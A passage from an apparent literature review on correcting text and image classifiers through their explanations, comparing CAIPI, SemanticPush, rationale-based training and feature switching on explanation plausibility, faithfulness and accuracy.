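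The L1 SVM learned whichever rule the annotator preferred. This is good evidence that corrections can change the basis for a classifier's predictions, because α₀ and α₁ come from the classifier's weights and not from LIME. Both rules are always right in this collection, so the result doesn't show that the new basis is better.

In a third experiment, Teso and Kersting added a false cue to Fashion MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of clothing in ten classes. They put a small patch in one corner of each image. The patch's shade indicated the class in the training images but was random in the test images. Instead of using active learning, they had the annotator correct every training image and trained a neural network (a multilayer perceptron) on all of them at once. Without corrections, the network classified 48% of the test images correctly. One counterexample per image raised this to 82%,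 three to 85% and five to 86%. Accuracy on the training images fell from 98% to between 92% and 94%, as one would expect if the network had stopped relying on the patch.

Teso and Kersting did not score explanations in this experiment, but Friedrich and colleagues did so in a similar one. They measured how strongly three explainers highlighted the false cue before and after training with counterexamples. The explainers were plain gradients, LIME, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from a later layer of an image network. The collections were the handwritten digits with grey squares, a clothing version with similar squares, and ISIC19, a set of skin-lesion photographs. The numbers are percentages, averaged over five runs:

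| | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 78.9 → 98.9 | 58.3 → 87.7 | 88.4 → 87.5 |
| False cue in gradients | 23.1 → 7.3 | 25.0 → 8.1 | 33.2 → 32.7 |
| False cue in Grad-CAM | 38.7 → 14.7 | 34.8 → 24.4 | 35.2 → 36.6 |
| False cue in LIME | 59.8 → 36.9 | 57.6 → 31.1 | 63.6 → 61.5 |

For digits and clothing, all three explainers put less emphasis on the square, and accuracy came close to that of a network trained on images without squares (98.8% and 89.1%). Because the explainers and the accuracy test agree, the networks very likely relied less on the square. But LIME still gave the square a score of 36.9% on the digits. Either the network still used the square in a way that rarely changed its predictions, or LIME overstated the square's role.

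Counterexamples had almost no effect on the skin lesions. A penalty on the Grad-CAM explanation did change the explanations there, lowering LIME's score for the false cue from 63.6% to 34.7%. But none of the six correction methods compared, including counterexamples, raised accuracy on the skin lesions.

### Four and ten classes of news

Kiefer and colleagues tested corrections on AG News (four classes) and the ten largest classes of Reuters. They compared CAIPI, extended CAIPI and SemanticPush with active learning without corrections over 200 rounds, with up to ten counterexamples per round. The AG News classifiers started with 1,276 labelled documents and the Reuters classifiers with about 79.

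During training, LIME listed 7 words for each AG News article and 15 for each Reuters report, while topicLIME listed 3 and 5 topics, respectively. Every 20 rounds, whichever strategy they were testing, Kiefer and colleagues used LIME to explain the test documents and compared the explanations with the word-based gold standard.

CAIPI's simulated annotator based its corrections on the same gold standard. SemanticPush's annotator used a different one, from a logistic regression that represents each document as a mixture of topics. This regression classified documents less accurately than the word-based one, with F1 scores of 0.74 versus 0.85 on AG News and 0.71 versus 0.80 on Reuters. SemanticPush's annotator was therefore less reliable, and its corrections were also less directly related to the test.

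The 2022 article covers XGBoost and a linear SVM. Kiefer's dissertation adds three classifiers on AG News: a random forest, which averages many decision trees, naive Bayes, and a multilayer perceptron. These are all the published explanatory accuracies:

| Training | AG News: XGBoost | AG News: random forest | AG News: naive Bayes | AG News: perceptron | Reuters: XGBoost | Reuters: SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
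| Labels only | 0.690 | 0.708 | 0.722 | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.786 |
| CAIPI | 0.683 | 0.708 | 0.715 | 0.727 | 0.739 | 0.785 |
| Extended CAIPI | 0.685 | 0.716 | 0.723 | 0.727 | 0.742 | 0.788 |
| SemanticPush | 0.711 | 0.726 | 0.731 | 0.726 | 0.768 | 0.796 |

CAIPI's scores are between 0.007 lower and 0.001 higher than those of plain active learning, and they are lower in four of the six comparisons. This is surprising because CAIPI's simulated annotator struck out exactly the words that would later count as wrong in the evaluation. Extended CAIPI did slightly better, scoring between 0.005 lower and 0.008 higher than plain active learning.

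SemanticPush gained between 0 and 0.027. For a document with five gold-standard words, a gain of 0.027 means that LIME finds one more of them in about one document out of seven. Changing the classifier made a bigger difference than correcting it. Without corrections, the SVM scored 0.045 higher than XGBoost on Reuters, and the multilayer perceptron scored 0.036 higher than XGBoost on AG News.

SemanticPush seems to help most when a classifier's explanations start furthest from the gold standard. On AG News, classifiers that started at 0.690, 0.708, 0.722 and 0.726 gained 0.021, 0.018, 0.009 and 0, respectively. On Reuters, XGBoost also started lower than the SVM and gained more.

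#### How certain are these differences?

Neither publication gives error bars or the number of repetitions for these scores, so readers can't tell whether the gains exceed the ordinary variation from retraining. SemanticPush scored higher than active learning in five comparisons and the same in the sixth. If the sign of each difference were random, all five differences would favor SemanticPush about 3% of the time. But the comparisons aren't independent, because four of them use the same collection and comparisons on the same collection share a topic model. The evidence for a gain with XGBoost is fairly good, since that gain is the largest and appears on both collections. Gains of about 0.01, as for naive Bayes and the SVM, could easily come from an unusual run.

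Kiefer and colleagues also report only one number for each combination, although they scored the explanations ten times during training. They don't say whether it is the final score or an average. If it is an average, SemanticPush could score higher because it improved the explanations earlier, even if active learning caught up by the end.

It is plausible that explanations improve early, because SemanticPush improved classification early. With XGBoost, it reached about 90% of its final F1 after 50 rounds and stayed ahead of the other strategies. With the SVM, it led at first but then stagnated. CAIPI did not reliably classify better than plain active learning, and Kiefer reports that it was clearly worse in some cases.

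#### Corrections or extra training data?

SemanticPush added up to 2,000 generated documents to the training set, while plain active learning added none. The words in these documents came from a topic model of the collection, and the simulated annotator chose topics using a regression trained on far more labels than the classifier had. This extra information might have improved the classifier even if the documents had been unrelated to its explanations.

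An experimenter could check this by generating the same number of documents from topics typical of each class, without looking at any explanation. If this raised explanatory accuracy just as much, the explanations would have contributed nothing. Extended CAIPI is a partial check, because it also generates documents from a gold standard, and a better one, but it gained little. This suggests that extra documents alone aren't enough, but the comparison is inconclusive because extended CAIPI repeats a few words many times, while SemanticPush's documents have a more natural mixture.

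### Why did CAIPI help in one study and not in the other?

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Teso and Kersting | Kiefer and colleagues, Kiefer |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Two | Four and ten |
| Classifier | Logistic regression | Five others |
| Gold standard | About a fifth of all words | The top tenth of words for each class |
| Counterexamples | Adapted from Zaidan and colleagues' method | Copies without the irrelevant words |
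| Repetitions | Ten-fold cross-validation | Not reported |

#### The number of classes

No published experiment seems to have varied only the number of classes, so this explanation is a conjecture. Corrections can be useful with many classes, since counterexamples worked well with ten in the image experiments. In the news experiments, CAIPI was no worse with ten classes than with four, and SemanticPush's gain with XGBoost was slightly larger with ten. But the conflicting results come from tasks with two classes and four, and no experiment tests the effect of that increase. Running CAIPI on just two of the AG News classes, with the same classifier and gold standard, would be a simple test.

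The number of classes could also affect the score without affecting the classifier. In a two-class task, a word that separates the classes is relevant to both, so one list of relevant words can be enough to score every explanation. Kiefer's gold standard has a separate list for each class. If the classifier mislabels a business article as "sports", LIME will list sports words, which won't match the business list. A correction that improved the reasons for "sports" would then not raise the score on this article.

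#### The classifier

Experiments show that the type of classifier can affect how explanations respond to correction. The L1 and L2 SVMs responded very differently to corrections on the same image task, and SemanticPush's gains on AG News ranged from 0 to 0.021 depending on the classifier. It is unclear whether this explains the conflict, because Kiefer did not test logistic regression. The closest match is the linear SVM on Reuters, which also gives each word a weight for each class, and CAIPI changed its score by −0.001. The two classifiers are so similar that the difference between them seems unlikely to explain the conflict by itself.

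#### Too few corrections

CAIPI can use a correction only when the classifier's prediction is right, and Kiefer and colleagues suspect that this rarely happens in active learning. They don't report how often it happened, so this too is a conjecture, and a rough calculation suggests that corrections were not very rare. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, at least 50 of the 200 predictions on AG News and 20 of those on Reuters should be right on average.

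The annotator would have had words to remove for most of those correct predictions, because LIME listed 15 words for a Reuters report and the list was free of errors only if all 15 were in the gold standard. Twenty corrections with ten counterexamples each would add 200 documents to a training set that began with 79, which should have been enough to have some effect, good or bad.

Extended CAIPI tests more directly whether a shortage of usable corrections was the main problem, because it also uses wrong predictions. If it was, the explanations should have clearly improved, but the largest gain was 0.008. The method's repetitive documents may have offset the benefit.

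Even numerous corrections can also fail to affect the trained model if they make up too small a part of its training data. Slany (2025) describes this as "catastrophic feedback forgetting" in *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*. On AG News, the ten counterexamples from one round equal less than 1% of the documents the classifier started with. On Reuters, they equal about 13%, yet CAIPI's scores did not rise there either. Slany studied images and tables, and left text to Kiefer's work.

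#### A false cue

Correction helped most in experiments with a planted cue that was misleading at test time. Such a cue is an obvious thing to correct, and removing it greatly improves accuracy. AG News and Reuters had no planted cue, so if the classifiers already relied mostly on sensible words, removing a few weak ones could hardly help.

This is plausible, but no one seems to have tested it on multi-class text. An experimenter could add a different code word to the training documents of each class, shuffle the code words in the test documents, and run CAIPI with and without the code words. A false cue seems neither necessary nor sufficient for correction to improve explanations. The newsgroup explanations improved after Teso and Kersting had removed the headers, though other accidental cues may have remained, and counterexamples failed to correct the false cue in the skin-lesion photographs.

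#### The gold standard

The simulated annotator bases its corrections on the gold standard, so errors in the gold standard lead to bad corrections. Kiefer suggests that SemanticPush begins to add "incorrect corrections" once the classifier becomes more accurate than the regression behind the gold standard. Kiefer thinks the multilayer perceptron is affected most because it is flexible enough to overfit to these mistakes, which would explain why its explanations didn't improve.

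This explanation fits the fading of SemanticPush's advantage over the rounds, but Kiefer did not test it by varying the quality of the gold standard. It also doesn't explain why CAIPI failed, because CAIPI had the more accurate gold standard. Kiefer recommends giving both methods gold standards of equal quality or having a real person make the corrections.

#### The counterexamples

CAIPI improved text explanations in one study but not in others. That study may have tested a noticeably different version of CAIPI from the others, because Teso and Kersting adapted Zaidan and colleagues' method for their text experiment. No experiment has compared the versions on the same documents.

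Some counterexamples may also do harm. Slany analysed random forests mathematically and found that counterexamples make the boundary between classes more likely to move, but not necessarily in a good direction. In a simulation, a filter could separate helpful counterexamples from unhelpful ones by checking whether the original case was typical of the data, and so avoid generating any from outliers. Uncertainty sampling can select unusual documents, and neither text study filtered its counterexamples this way. If helpful and harmful counterexamples roughly cancelled out, that could explain CAIPI's slightly negative results, but this is again a guess.

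### What can a higher score mean?

Suppose explanatory accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.72 after corrections. The classifier may now rely on different features, LIME's explanations may have become more faithful to the classifier, or both the classifier and its explanations may have moved closer to the reference model without otherwise improving. The score can also rise because the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

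#### The classifier changed its reasons

Corrections are meant to do this, and the image experiments provide good evidence that they can. For text, an experimenter could test for it directly. In a logistic regression, the coefficients of the words the annotator struck out should shrink more than they do after retraining without corrections. XGBoost has no such coefficients, but the experimenter could check whether deleting the struck-out words from test documents changes the predictions less than it did before. Neither test depends on LIME, so an improvement in LIME couldn't be mistaken for a change in the classifier.

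#### LIME became more faithful

LIME's lists could improve even if the classifier kept relying on the same words. CAIPI's counterexamples have missing words, like the copies of a text that LIME runs the classifier on. Training on these counterexamples could make the classifier respond more consistently to such texts, so that a linear surrogate fits it better and LIME finds important words that it used to miss. Madsen and colleagues trained classifiers on masked text for a related reason.

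An experimenter could detect this by measuring local fidelity before and after the corrections. Kiefer and colleagues measured it only before the first correction, when they compared LIME with topicLIME. If the surrogate's R² had risen from, say, 0.70 to 0.80 along with explanatory accuracy, at least part of the gain in accuracy might have come from the explainer.

SemanticPush could have the opposite effect. Its generated documents train the classifier on words that occur together, and a classifier that relies more on combinations of words is harder for a linear surrogate to approximate. The explanations could then match the gold standard better while describing the classifier less accurately.

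#### Everything moved towards the reference model

A simulated annotator's corrections reflect only what its reference model has learned. In the news experiments, the corrections and the scores both came from logistic regressions trained on the same labelled documents. A classifier that learns to match such a regression will score higher, even if the regression relies on accidental patterns.

SemanticPush's results fit this reading. On AG News, the four classifiers' scores ranged from 0.690 to 0.726 without corrections and from 0.711 to 0.731 with SemanticPush. The range may have narrowed because the classifiers all learned from the same regression and so became more alike, but it would also have narrowed if the classifiers with the worst reasons had the most room for improvement.

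This would also explain part of the difference between classifiers before any correction. A linear SVM works much like a logistic regression, while XGBoost splits documents with decision trees. The SVM's higher score on Reuters may reflect this resemblance rather than better reasons.

Scoring the explanations against words that people had marked, and that the simulated annotator had never used, would help separate the two possibilities. If SemanticPush's gain disappeared, that would mean the classifier had only learned to imitate the regression. If the gain remained, that would mean the explanations had also become more plausible to people, though not necessarily more faithful.

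#### The classifier made fewer mistakes

Explanatory accuracy can also rise just because more predictions are right. Suppose explanations score 0.80 on average when the prediction is right and 0.30 when it is wrong. A classifier that is right 80% of the time then has an explanatory accuracy of 0.8 · 0.80 + 0.2 · 0.30 = 0.70. If it becomes right 84% of the time and the two averages stay the same, its explanatory accuracy rises to 0.84 · 0.80 + 0.16 · 0.30 = 0.72.

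This gain of 0.02 is about as large as SemanticPush's gains with XGBoost, and SemanticPush did improve classification in the same experiments. A fairer comparison would include only the test documents that both classifiers got right. Neither publication gives separate scores for those documents, so better classification may account for most of the gain.

#### Missing measurements

No published study seems to have measured both the faithfulness and the stability of a text classifier's explanations before and after an annotator corrected them in rounds. Friedrich and colleagues come closest, but with images. They checked three explainers and accuracy on misleading test images. Stability has been studied even less. Teso and Kersting used a vote over ten LIME runs, which reduces noise in the explainer but doesn't show how corrections affect the stability of explanations.

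The experiment could use existing methods to compare classifiers trained with and without corrections on explanatory accuracy, the surrogate's R², normalised removal scores and the overlap between repeated explanations. If explanatory accuracy rose and the other scores did not change, this would suggest that the basis for the classifier's predictions had changed while the explainer stayed equally reliable.

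### When the chosen documents give a false impression

Teso and Kersting, like Kiefer, scored explanations on separate test documents. But a person who corrects a classifier sees only the documents chosen for correction, which may leave out its most confident mistakes. The predictions and local explanations in each round add up to a story about the classifier that may be too favourable. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) call this narrative bias in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*.

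To measure the effect, Popordanoska and colleagues compared the classifier's performance on the chosen cases with its performance on test cases:

narrative bias = F1 on the chosen cases − F1 on the test cases

A positive bias means that the chosen cases make the classifier look better than it is. On the artificial data with small red clusters among blue points, uncertainty sampling gave an average bias of 0.34. The classifier's average F1 was 0.52 on the test cases, but someone judging it by the chosen cases would have put it at about 0.86.

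Popordanoska and colleagues then tested 15 ordinary collections, such as medical and credit records. On 12 of these, the bias under uncertainty sampling was negative, so the chosen cases made the classifier look worse than it was. This is normally expected, because uncertainty sampling selects difficult cases. When they flipped the labels in ten small clusters of each collection and gave mistakes in those clusters a large penalty, the bias became positive on all 15. Uncertainty sampling therefore risks overselling a classifier mainly when the classifier makes clusters of confident mistakes, which are common when some classes are much smaller than others.

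Popordanoska and colleagues' remedy is a global explanation, which summarizes the whole classifier. A program fits a decision tree to the classifier's predictions and turns it into a list of rules, usually five to 30. The person looks for a rule that seems wrong and supplies a case that contradicts it. With a simulated person, this raised average F1 on the artificial data from 0.52 to 0.70 but made little difference on most of the ordinary collections. To limit the extra effort for the person, the researchers suggest using global explanations alongside local ones, for example by switching to them occasionally.

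All of these tasks had two classes and none used text. The experiment also measured whether the chosen cases made the classifier's predictions look better than they were, not whether they did the same for its reasons. Popordanoska and colleagues argue that local explanations can create the same bias, but most collections have no correct explanations to measure it against. A gold standard would make this comparison possible for text, and Teso and Kersting already plotted explanation quality for both the chosen messages and the test messages, which the annotator did not see. Corrections improved both in their two-class task.

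In a collection with many small classes, such as the full Reuters R52, an editor could see the lists improve each round and stop correcting too early. Adding a few randomly chosen documents to each session would give the editor a less biased sample, although a small class might still not appear for a long time.

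## Does training neural classifiers on human-marked words improve their explanations?

In most research on neural text classifiers, people mark the words that justify each document's label before training begins, rather than correcting explanations in rounds. A developer then trains the network once on the labels and the marked words, which researchers call rationales.

Such experiments can show whether training a network on human-marked words improves its explanations. Because people mark the words, the results don't depend on a reference model, as they do with simulated annotators. But the experiments can't show whether correcting a classifier's actual mistakes helps. The annotators never see an explanation, so they can't object to one that relies on "Posting" or "gold", and they probably spend much of their time marking words the network would have found anyway. A single round of training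 also can't show whether small corrections add up over many rounds.

Most of these experiments add a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss + λ · explanation loss

The explanation loss measures the gap between the network's attributions and the human marks, and λ sets its strength. Ross and colleagues' penalty only discourages reliance on irrelevant words, whereas this loss also encourages reliance on relevant ones.

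### Hate speech in three classes

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained BERT on the same three-class collection of social media posts that Muscato and colleagues used. BERT contains many attention heads, each of which computes how much weight to give every word when combining information from the text. They used the weights of one head as the explanation and trained them to match the words that at least half of the annotators had marked.

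They compared the result with scores that Mathew and colleagues had published in 2021, which include a recurrent network (one that reads a text word by word) with and without training on the marks:

| Network and training | Explanation | Match rate | Word F1 | Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | Attention | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 | 69.0% |
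| BERT, one head trained on marks | Attention | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 | 69.6% |
| Recurrent, labels only | Attention | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | −0.001 | 62.1% |
| Recurrent, trained on marks | Attention | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 | 62.9% |
| Recurrent, labels only | LIME | 0.162 | 0.386 | 0.650 | 0.308 | −0.075 | 62.1% |
| Recurrent, trained on marks | LIME | 0.174 | 0.407 | 0.685 | 0.343 | −0.075 | 62.9% |

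The match rate uses a Jaccard cutoff of 0.5, and "ranking" is the area under the precision-recall curve.

BERT's match rate quadrupled, but its ranking of the marked words got slightly worse. Both can happen if the number of words an explanation highlights gets closer to the number people marked. Suppose people marked two words and an explanation ranks them first and second. If it highlights its top five words, the Jaccard index is 2/5 and the explanation doesn't count as a match. Highlighting only the top two raises the index to 1, which counts as a match, although the ranking is the same. The higher match rate is therefore weak evidence that BERT learned better reasons.

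Of the two removal scores for BERT, sufficiency improved (lower is better), but comprehensiveness worsened, falling by 0.030. Accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points, less than its standard deviation of 0.7 points over five training runs. In this comparison, training on the marked words made the explanations more similar to human ones on two of the three measures, with no visible loss of accuracy, but did not clearly make them more faithful.

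The recurrent network allows a better test, because LIME played no part in its training. The ranking score rose by 0.198 for the attention weights but by only 0.035 for LIME. LIME's comprehensiveness also rose by 0.035, and its sufficiency did not change. Plausibility and faithfulness rose together here, but the gains are small and comprehensiveness isn't strictly comparable between classifiers. When Mathew and colleagues trained BERT on the marks with their own method, LIME's ranking score fell from 0.747 to 0.722.

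Whether plausibility and faithfulness rise together can also depend on the choice of scores. Muscato and colleagues trained several classifiers on Portuguese comments in two classes. One learned from the words that a majority of annotators had marked, and another from graded marks, which give each word a degree of importance. The first classifier's explanations were more plausible by word F1 (0.745 versus 0.322) and more faithful by ordinary comprehensiveness (0.454 versus 0.142). On the scores that use the attention weights directly, they were again more plausible (0.831 versus 0.663) but less faithful (0.430 versus 0.554). Huang and Chan criticised this second kind of faithfulness score because it depends on how much text the test leaves in place, and that dependence may explain the reversal.

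### Does the network use the marked words?

Early results suggested that networks trained on human-marked words rely on them more. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) trained a language model on short film reviews. Training on marks hardly changed its accuracy on short reviews (94.2% without marks, 94.1% with them), but raised its accuracy on a different collection, of long film reviews, from 89.8% to 95.5%. In a three-class task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the best version raised F1 on an unfamiliar collection from 46.2 to 55.3. A natural explanation is that the marks taught the model to use words that matter everywhere instead of quirks of one collection, but the main experiments measured only how well the model classified, not which words it used.

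Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested that explanation on the same short film reviews. They trained one explainer to match the marks, then checked whether other explainers also gave more weight to the marked words. If only the trained explainer does, the network has probably learned to produce a human-looking explanation while still basing its classifications on other words.

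The experimenters trained either the attention weights of the top layer or attention rollout, which combines the weights of all the layers. They tried each with two training methods. One added the explanation loss to the classification loss. The other set a strict limit on the explanation loss, close to the lowest value the network could reach, so that training couldn't sacrifice agreement with the human-marked words for accuracy. They used ALTI and DecompX, which trace each word's contribution through the network, only for checking.

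The first four columns of numbers give plausibility, from 0 to 100, on short reviews. The last two give the classifier's F1:

| Training | Attention | Rollout | ALTI | DecompX | F1, short reviews | F1, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Attention, added loss | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Attention, strict limit | 87.6 | 28.2 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
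| Rollout, added loss | 37.0 | 28.7 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| Rollout, strict limit | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

Training the top layer's attention more than doubled its plausibility but hardly changed that of rollout or DecompX. The network could reduce the explanation loss by changing its top layer while still using unmarked words in the layers below. Similarly, in Friedrich and colleagues' image network, a penalty on gradients removed the false cue from gradient explanations but not from LIME's. Eilertsen and colleagues trained and scored a single attention head, so their higher match rate could have the same cause.

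Only a strict limit on an explainer that covers the whole network made all the explainers more plausible. This is good evidence that the network relied more on the marked words, because four explainers are unlikely to shift this far together by accident. The evidence is indirect, though, since Ferreira and colleagues compared explainers and did not delete words. The whole-network limit lowered F1 by 3.3 points on short reviews and 1.4 on long ones. With a strict limit on gradients multiplied by the input, F1 on long reviews fell to 75.8 and varied widely between runs.

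The networks that relied most on marked words therefore did worse on unfamiliar reviews. Those with a small gain there had barely changed which words they used, so greater reliance on marked words can't explain the gain. Ferreira and colleagues, who trained each version 15 times, found that training on marks mainly prevented occasional bad runs. Joshi and colleagues trained each version only three times, and their label-only model's accuracy on long reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so a few unlucky runs could have made the benefit of training on marks look larger than it was.

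These results come from one language model and one two-class task. The training marks also came from applying a rule to people's ratings of phrases, so they may be less accurate than marks people make directly.

### Would more labels do the same?

Annotators who mark words could spend that time labelling more documents. If extra labels improve the explanations just as much, the marks themselves aren't responsible for the improvement. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares the two uses of time on pathology reports with 69 classes, one for each site where a cancer can begin.

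Metzner and colleagues added each passage that specialists had marked to the training set, as a separate document with the same label as its report. They started from 87,252 reports and added either 96,679 marked passages or 96,679 more labelled reports, with the same distribution of classes. They tested Clinical Longformer, a language model for long medical texts, and a version with extra attention to words and phrases:

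| Training data | Accuracy, standard | Macro-F1, standard | Accuracy, extra attention | Macro-F1, extra attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| Reports and marked passages | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| Reports and more reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

The passages clearly improved only the macro-F1 of the version with extra attention, and additional reports gave higher scores throughout.

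Metzner and colleagues evaluated explanations by measuring how much of the specialists' marks the most heavily weighted words covered in 2,446 test reports. Training on reports and passages gave the highest coverage. The passages had a clear advantage over more reports with attention to phrases, but with attention to single words, training on more reports gave similarly high coverage. Without the comparison to more reports, the improvement with single-word attention would have seemed to come from the marks, although ordinary labels could also produce it.

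Better classification may be part of the reason, as it may have been for SemanticPush. Coverage was higher for correct predictions, and both kinds of extra data made more predictions correct.

The marked passages were also largely unnecessary for classification. When Metzner and colleagues deleted them from the training reports, the version with extra attention still reached 90.0% accuracy on complete reports, although its macro-F1 fell from 0.597 to 0.579. The rest of a report evidently contains enough evidence for most diagnoses, so a network can usually classify reports correctly without concentrating on the words a specialist would choose.

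The control matched the number of added documents but not their length or cost. A marked passage averaged about 14 words and a training report about 594, so the additional reports contained roughly 40 times as much text as the marked passages. The specialists marked passages only in reports where they disagreed with an automatic coding system, so these reports may be unusual. The coverage scores measure only plausibility, because Metzner and colleagues did not run removal tests on the attention weights.

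A fairer comparison would give both kinds of annotation the same amount of time. Joshi and colleagues did this for accuracy, using short film reviews. Crowdworkers took an average of 141 seconds to label a review, 110 seconds to mark the words in a review with a known label, and 263 seconds to do both. Joshi and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled reviews and used these times to calculate how many annotations could be added in a given period. On average, 30 minutes of marking, enough for 16 reviews, gave about the same accuracy as 24 hours of labelling, enough for 615. With 48 hours, labelling more reviews improved accuracy more than marking words did.

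Sixteen marked reviews are probably not worth 615 labels. Small numbers of new labels slightly lowered accuracy at first, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to differences between the new annotators and the original ones. This made labelling look less useful than it would be with consistent annotators. Their result still shows that marking can be worth the effort when time is short, while Metzner and colleagues' result favours labels when documents are plentiful. Metzner and colleagues agree with Zaidan and colleagues that marking a document while labelling it makes the best use of an annotator's time, since the annotator has to read it anyway.

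### Which marks help?

If some marks are more useful than others, a developer could keep only the useful ones. Sufficiency looks like a good way to find them, because marked words that are enough on their own for a classifier to predict the label should be good words to learn from.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested this idea in November 2025 with BERT, ModernBERT and two small models that read from left to right, on 14 versions of six datasets. The researchers trained the attention weights of each model's last layer to match the words people had marked. Of the 56 combinations of model and dataset, 27 had a higher average F1 with the marks than without them, about as many as chance would give. Only ten of these gains were consistent across training runs, and five of those were BERT's. The largest was in BERT's recognition of arguments about unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by 14%,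 compared with 1% on familiar topics.

Sufficiency did not predict these gains. With BERT, gains tended to be larger on datasets with more sufficient marks, but the correlation rested on six datasets and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The other models showed at most weak correlations. When the experimenters looked at individual texts, predictions were sometimes more accurate on those where the unmarked words contributed most, the opposite of what they had expected. They also trained models to identify the marked words, and success at this was unrelated to sufficiency. The experiments measured classification, not explanations, so they don't show whether more sufficient marks would improve explanations.

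Metzner and colleagues also got mixed results when they filtered marks by sufficiency. Removing the least sufficient passages raised the standard model's macro-F1 from 0.571 to 0.586, but a much stricter filter raised it only to 0.580. With the extra attention, the mild filter barely changed macro-F1 and the strict one lowered it.

The choice of words may not always matter for accuracy. Muscato and colleagues trained some classifiers on randomly sampled words. On the English posts in three classes, accuracy was 65.9% with random words and 69.6% with words marked by a majority. On the Portuguese comments, it was 90.4% with both. These are single training runs, but the Portuguese result suggests that when a classifier trained on human-marked words does well, human judgement is not necessarily the reason.

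A person correcting a classifier in rounds supplies relatively few marks, so it matters whether small numbers help. Metzner and colleagues also tried adding only 100, 500 or 1,000 passages for each of ten common cancer sites. With the extra attention, macro-F1 fell from 0.597 to between 0.583 and 0.590. The effect on individual sites was erratic. For kidney cancer, the standard model's F1 was 0.521 with no passages, 0.554 with 500 and 0.432 with 1,000. They suggest that a small number of short passages may act as noise because they look different from full reports. CAIPI's counterexamples may avoid this problem because they keep most of the original document, but SemanticPush's generated documents may not.

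Joshi and colleagues got better results by marking only a few reviews, provided they chose the right ones. They marked the 5% of training reviews in which a model trained only on labels gave its top words the least weight. Accuracy on long reviews was 96.5%, slightly higher than when they marked every training review. Marking 50% of the reviews, chosen in the same way, gave only 93.5%, and they could not fully explain the drop.

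Choosing the reviews in which the model gave the correct class the lowest probability worked badly. With half the reviews marked, accuracy fell to 87.1% on short reviews and 76.7% on long ones, although the results varied greatly between runs. This supports the concern from Satriani and colleagues' results with photos that uncertain predictions are a poor choice for explanation corrections. However, this selection method differs from uncertainty sampling, which doesn't use the correct class.

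## What changes when real people give the corrections?

The simulated annotators in the news experiments gave every document its correct class and followed their gold standard without error for 200 rounds. People mislabel documents, overlook words, disagree and get tired, and the explanation they see can influence what they mark. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) notes that simulation is faster and cheaper but that its results may not hold for real people. The survey covers 15 studies that used feedback on explanations to repair language-processing models. Ten involved real people, four simulated them, and one doesn't report which it used.

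### Corrections that retrain a text classifier

One of the ten is an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues that resembles CAIPI. Crowdworkers looked at LIME's explanations of ten predictions by an SVM trained on newsgroup messages and marked words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the SVM. They did this three times. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that the classifier generalised better after every round.

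CAIPI adds copies of one message without the marked word, whereas this method deletes the word from all the training messages. The classifier then can't rely on that word, but one careless mark can also remove a useful word from the whole training set. The deleted words would disappear from later explanations even if the classifier's remaining reasons were no better.

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) tested whether people give more useful feedback when they can see an explanation. They recruited 360 crowdworkers to review emails about hockey or baseball. Half of the workers had a poor classifier trained on 16 emails, and half had a good one trained on 200. Each person read 20 emails with the predicted sport, and half of the people also saw the three words that mattered most to the classifier. A third of the people gave no feedback, a third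 confirmed or corrected the sport, and a third named three important words per email and the sport each word indicated.

The researchers applied the feedback after the sessions. They either added the 20 labelled emails to the training data or changed the classifier's weights for the named words, raising each by 20% for the chosen sport and lowering it by 20% for the other. Average accuracy on test emails was:

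| Feedback from one person | Poor classifier | Good classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| 20 labels | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| About 60 words | 86.2% | 95.8% |

Real people can therefore improve a text classifier by naming words, especially when the classifier has had little training. But accuracy after feedback differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between people who had seen the explanations and people who had not. This counts against the idea that people need to see a classifier's reasons to correct it. The experiment was incomplete, though, because people named good words instead of striking out bad ones. The test emails also came from the same collection as the training emails, so any false cues in the collection would still have helped the classifier on the test emails.

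#### Switching off features

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) had a different worry, that correcting explanations one at a time could improve individual predictions but make the classifier worse overall. In their method, *FIND*, people judge parts of the classifier instead of its explanations of single documents.

The classifiers were convolutional networks, which detect short phrases. Each network turned a text into 30 numbers, called features, and its last layer weighted them to choose a class. For each feature, ten crowdworkers saw a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most and said which class those phrases suggested. If the majority disagreed with the network's weights, the researchers switched the feature off:

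p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

Here f is the row of features, W holds their weights for each class, and b holds the constants. Q is a table of ones with a column of zeros for each feature that is switched off, and ⊙ multiplies W and Q entry by entry. The researchers then retrained only the last layer.

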